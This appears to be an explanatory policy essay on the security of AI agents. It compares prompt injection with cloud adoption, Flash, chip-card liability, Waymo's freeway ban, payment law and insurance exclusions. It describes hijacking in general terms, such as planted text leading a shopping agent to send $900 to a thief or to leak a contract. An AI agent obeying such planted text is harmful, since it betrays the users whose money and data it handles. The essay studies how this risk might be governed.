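In 2008 the research firm IDC asked 244 executives about renting computing power and software over the internet, and security was their top concern (*IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2*, 2008). It remained at or near the top in other surveys. CRN's *IDC* reports the same three leading worries in 2009 as in 2008. Forrester's *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption* found security among the main reasons companies weren't using cloud servers. Security Today's *Almost Half Of IT Professionals Say Cloud Computing Risks Outweigh Benefits* (2010) covers a survey of 1,809 Americans by ISACA, a professional association. *Security Concerns Top Organizations' Cloud Inhibitors List* (Samson, 2016) still ranked security first in Central and Eastern Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa.

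Spending grew more than fivefold over roughly the same years. The amounts below are IDC's estimates for public cloud services worldwide, some of which it made before the year was over:

| Year | What surveys found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4% of smaller firms rented virtual servers, up from 2% in 2008 (Forrester) | $17.4 billion |
| 2010 | Nearly half of IT professionals thought the risks outweighed the benefits (Security Today) | $21.5 billion |
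| 2013 | | $47.4 billion |
| 2016 | Security the top obstacle in two regions (Samson) | $96.5 billion |

That is growth of about 28% a year for seven years. Surveys can't rule out that growth would have been faster, perhaps 40% a year, if nobody had worried about security. From 2010 on, though, companies did not wait for the security problem to go away.

Security worries did affect what customers used the cloud for. Only 10% of the organisations in the ISACA survey planned to use it for their most critical systems. Customers started with less sensitive work and moved the rest later, roughly as the five countries' security agencies now advise for agents. Governments also gave nervous buyers precedents to cite. In 2011 the US government set up FedRAMP, a programme that checks a cloud provider's security once on behalf of many agencies, and in 2013 the CIA signed a cloud contract with Amazon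 worth a reported $600 million.

In the 2026 surveys, most buyers worry about agents and plan to spend more on them, much as buyers did with cloud services. The comparison is weaker on whether the worry was justified. A company that moved its email to a large provider stopped running its own mail server, which was often poorly secured, so the move could make it safer overall. A company that gives an agent access to its email keeps every weakness it had before and adds a new one, because strangers can manipulate the agent through the messages it reads. Cloud providers could also keep customers' data separate with ordinary software, whereas an agent has to mix the user's instructions with outside text to be useful.

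### Ten years of patching Flash

Adobe Flash was a browser plug-in that played video, games and animations, and for a long time most of the web depended on it. It was also one of the easiest ways to break into a computer. Adobe patched it constantly, fixing more than 300 vulnerabilities in 2015 alone, but attackers kept finding more.

Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone. In an open letter in April 2010, Steve Jobs gave security among his reasons, along with crashes and battery life. He also had a commercial motive, since Flash would have let developers reach iPhone users without writing apps for Apple. Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers in November 2011 but continued developing it for desktop computers.

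In July 2015 somebody leaked the files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The files included working attacks on Flash flaws that Adobe hadn't known about. Mozilla blocked Flash in Firefox until Adobe had patched them, and Facebook's head of security, Alex Stamos, called on Adobe to set a date for ending Flash altogether. In July 2017 Adobe announced, together with the main browser makers, that it would end Flash at the end of 2020. It kept to that date, and in January 2021 it blocked the plug-in from playing anything.

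Flash ended more than ten years after Steve Jobs's letter criticizing it, and by then hardly anybody missed it. Google said in 2017 that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash on a given day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. By that time, browsers could play video and animation without a plug-in, and Chrome had begun using those built-in features by default. The platform owners removed Flash once websites had a replacement.

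Of the five products, Flash probably had the flaws most like an agent's. Each patch worked, but new flaws kept appearing. Unlike Flash's customers, though, an agent's customers have no replacement to move to, because every agent that reads text from strangers has the same weakness.

### A copied card and who pays for it

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who reads it once can make a working copy. A chip produces a new code each time, so a thief can't use copied data to forge a second chip card. Britain's banks and shops adopted chips in the early 2000s. Most American banks and shops didn't, even though the stripe's weakness was well known, and even after thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013.

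American shops had little incentive to install chip readers. If a criminal used a copied card in a shop, the bank that had issued the card normally took the loss, but the shop would have had to pay for the reader that could have prevented it.

Visa announced in August 2011 that this would change, and the other big card networks followed. From October 1, 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card fell on whichever side had failed to adopt the chip. If the customer's card had a chip and the shop could only read stripes, the shop's side paid. If the bank hadn't put a chip in the card, the bank paid, as it did when both sides had upgraded. No law required anyone to buy anything, and shops that preferred to risk the fraud could keep their old readers. (Fuel pumps, which are expensive to convert, got until April 2021.)

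| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US shops accepting Visa chip cards | 392,000 (September 2015) | 3.7 million (June 2019) |
| Counterfeit fraud, all US shops, by Visa's count | | down 62% by March 2019 |
| Counterfeit fraud, shops with chip readers, by Visa's count | | down 87% by March 2019 |
| All in-person card fraud, by the Federal Reserve's count | $3.68 billion (2015) | $2.91 billion (2016) |
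| Online and other remote card fraud, by the Federal Reserve's count | $3.40 billion (2015) | $4.57 billion (2016) |

The 87% somewhat overstates the chip's effect, because criminals with copied cards could go to a shop that hadn't upgraded. The 62% avoids this problem and is still a large fall. However, total card fraud rose by about $0.4 billion in the first year, because remote fraud grew by more than in-person fraud shrank. Chips don't protect purchases made on a website. Some of the increase would have happened anyway as people shopped more online, but thieves who could no longer copy cards had good reason to switch to remote fraud.

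The rule worked quickly for reasons that mostly don't apply to agents. The better technology already existed, so a shop that wanted to avoid the losses could buy a reader. If a court now made agent vendors pay for every hijacking, they would have no equivalent to buy. They could only restrict their agents, withdraw them, or pay for the losses and raise their prices.

The chip is also the wrong kind of defence against a hijacked agent. It proves that a card is genuine, but the agent is logged in as the user and has her real card, so an identity check would let its purchases through.

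### Waymo and the freeways

Of the five products, only driverless cars needed a government permit from the start. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to carry paying passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each phase for cars. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

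The mileage alone can't show much. Average human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A driverless car ten times as dangerous would average 1.9 over that distance, and if crashes are independent, it would still have about a 15% chance of completing the phase without one. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case.

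Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had permission to carry passengers on California's freeways, and in 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks there and elsewhere. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo describes what happened:

- On April 11 and 19, cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes.
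- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- On June 8 it decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. It began sending out new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

The second restriction lasted 37 days, although on July 29 *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could update every one within two weeks. An agent vendor that hosts its own model is in a similar position.

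But the problem recurred after the repair. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an onlooker's video of it spread widely. On November 11, the state changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways. The state cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

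California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo also took its passengers off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to "evaluate our performance". Waymo may also have had Cruise in mind. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxis a little over a year after the accident.

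### A good record on other roads

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, over 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that anyone can download.

An independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

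California's ban applies only to freeways, and Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether its cars are safe there. It covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Waymo also can't yet draw firm conclusions about deaths. At the national average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance, so one fatal crash more or less would change the result a lot.

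The state could also reasonably hold Waymo to a stricter standard than the average, because road workers gain nothing from a passenger's quicker trip to the airport and never agreed to the risk. Waymo argues against waiting for perfection because people die in ordinary cars in the meantime. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that releasing a slightly better driver early prevents more harm than releasing a far better one late. That argument supports allowing robotaxis on city streets, but not a feature that repeatedly drives into roadworks.

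Nobody can make this comparison for AI agents, because vendors publish neither the number of tasks their agents carry out nor the number of hijackings. There is also no good figure for how often human assistants fall for fraudulent emails per thousand emails read. Even for self-driving cars, the data was limited. The Insurance Institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish their mileage, and it had to discard more than three-quarters of the 736 relevant crashes as too minor. A vendor who claims that an agent is safer than a person may be right, but is guessing without these figures.

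Cars can also kill, so their failures are more serious and harder to overlook. Other drivers filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280, but an agent might send a copy of a contract to a stranger without anyone noticing.

### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

No rule like the card networks' exists for agents. Suppose planted text makes a shopping agent send $900 to a thief. Under US rules on electronic payments, a bank must generally refund most of an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's account. But if the customer gave another person access to the account, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. This exception was meant for relatives and employees, and it is unclear how it applies to an agent that she chose to use and a stranger then took over. The vendor's terms of use may also leave her with the loss.

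The card networks are the most likely source of a clearer rule, because they can impose one by contract, as they did in 2015. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes in which an agent pays with a token, a substitute card number that the network can restrict to particular purchases. If the network also keeps a record of what the user approved, it could charge the vendor for any purchase the user didn't approve. That would cover stolen payments but not a leaked document or a resignation letter, which card networks don't handle.

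The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, goes a little further. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers can't escape liability to injured consumers through their terms of use. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so a consumer could sue the vendor of an agent that deleted their family photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the $900.

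### What insurers won't cover

Several insurers have so far moved to exclude AI claims from their policies, although they could instead reward vendors who wait by charging less for safer agents. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims by other people. One clause excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had all asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the clauses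 at that point.

Insurers may have adopted these exclusions because they fear many losses on the same day, not because they expect agents to cause enormous losses on average. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000 to a hijacking (invented numbers). The expected cost is $5 million a year. If the hijackings are independent, the actual cost will nearly always be between $4 million and $6 million, and the insurer can cover it by charging each company a little over $500. If one attack text works on every company, the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other, which could ruin it even though the average cost is the same.

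Prompt injection falls somewhere between these cases. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault at one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

An exclusion leaves the same company legally responsible but without its insurer's help paying, which could decide whether a small business uses the agent at all. Like other kinds of caution among buyers, this would reduce what the vendor loses by delaying release. The effect is probably small for now, since the clauses are optional and many customers may not have read their renewal documents.

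Exclusions can also create a market for separate insurance. In 2014 the same standard-setter introduced clauses that removed data breaches from general liability policies, and companies increasingly bought cyber insurance. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, cyber insurers began refusing customers who didn't use basic protections such as a second login step. Something similar may be starting for AI. In 2025 Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London, and a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, published a security standard for agents, to go with insurance for companies that pass an audit. If enough buyers insist on such cover, a vendor whose agent fails the audit would lose sales until it improved the agent. But insurers need to know how often agents are hijacked and how much each hijacking costs, and hardly anyone collects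 that data.

### Who could ban or license an agent

A few companies could block an AI agent, as the browser makers blocked Flash. Google could remove Claude's extension from its store, Apple decides what runs on an iPhone, and large websites can try to turn agents away. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop the agent in its Comet browser from shopping in customers' accounts, accusing Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Amazon cited security concerns, but like Apple in 2010, it also had a business reason, since it offers its own AI shopping assistant.

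A general ban on AI agents is unlikely because the companies that could impose one sell agents themselves. In 2017 Google and Microsoft lost little by dropping another company's plug-in. Today Google would have to ban its own Chrome agent too, or explain to competition authorities why it had banned only its rivals' agents. Employers are freer to act, and some blocked OpenClaw, but each controls only its own computers.

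AI agents have no close equivalent to the permit either. No agency in the United States has to approve an agent before it goes on sale. The government can still intervene afterwards, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model. Neither power requires a company to pass each stage before beginning the next, as California's permit system does.

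California's stages would apply fairly naturally to AI agents. Testing with a safety driver resembles an agent that asks for approval before each important step, and driverless testing resembles one that acts without approval for a limited group of users. The state can also restrict a permit by place, speed, weather or number of cars, so it could bar Waymo from freeways but still allow it on city streets. A regulator with similar powers over agents could suspend unattended payments while letting the agent continue to draft emails.

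The main difficulty would be knowing when to use them. California learned of the November incidents within days because they happened on public roads in front of the police, and the failure was easy to define because the car had driven into a closed lane. A regulator of agents would rarely have such witnesses. A standard security test before release would help, but it could still miss problems. Waymo's software had passed the company's own checks before it returned to the freeway in June.
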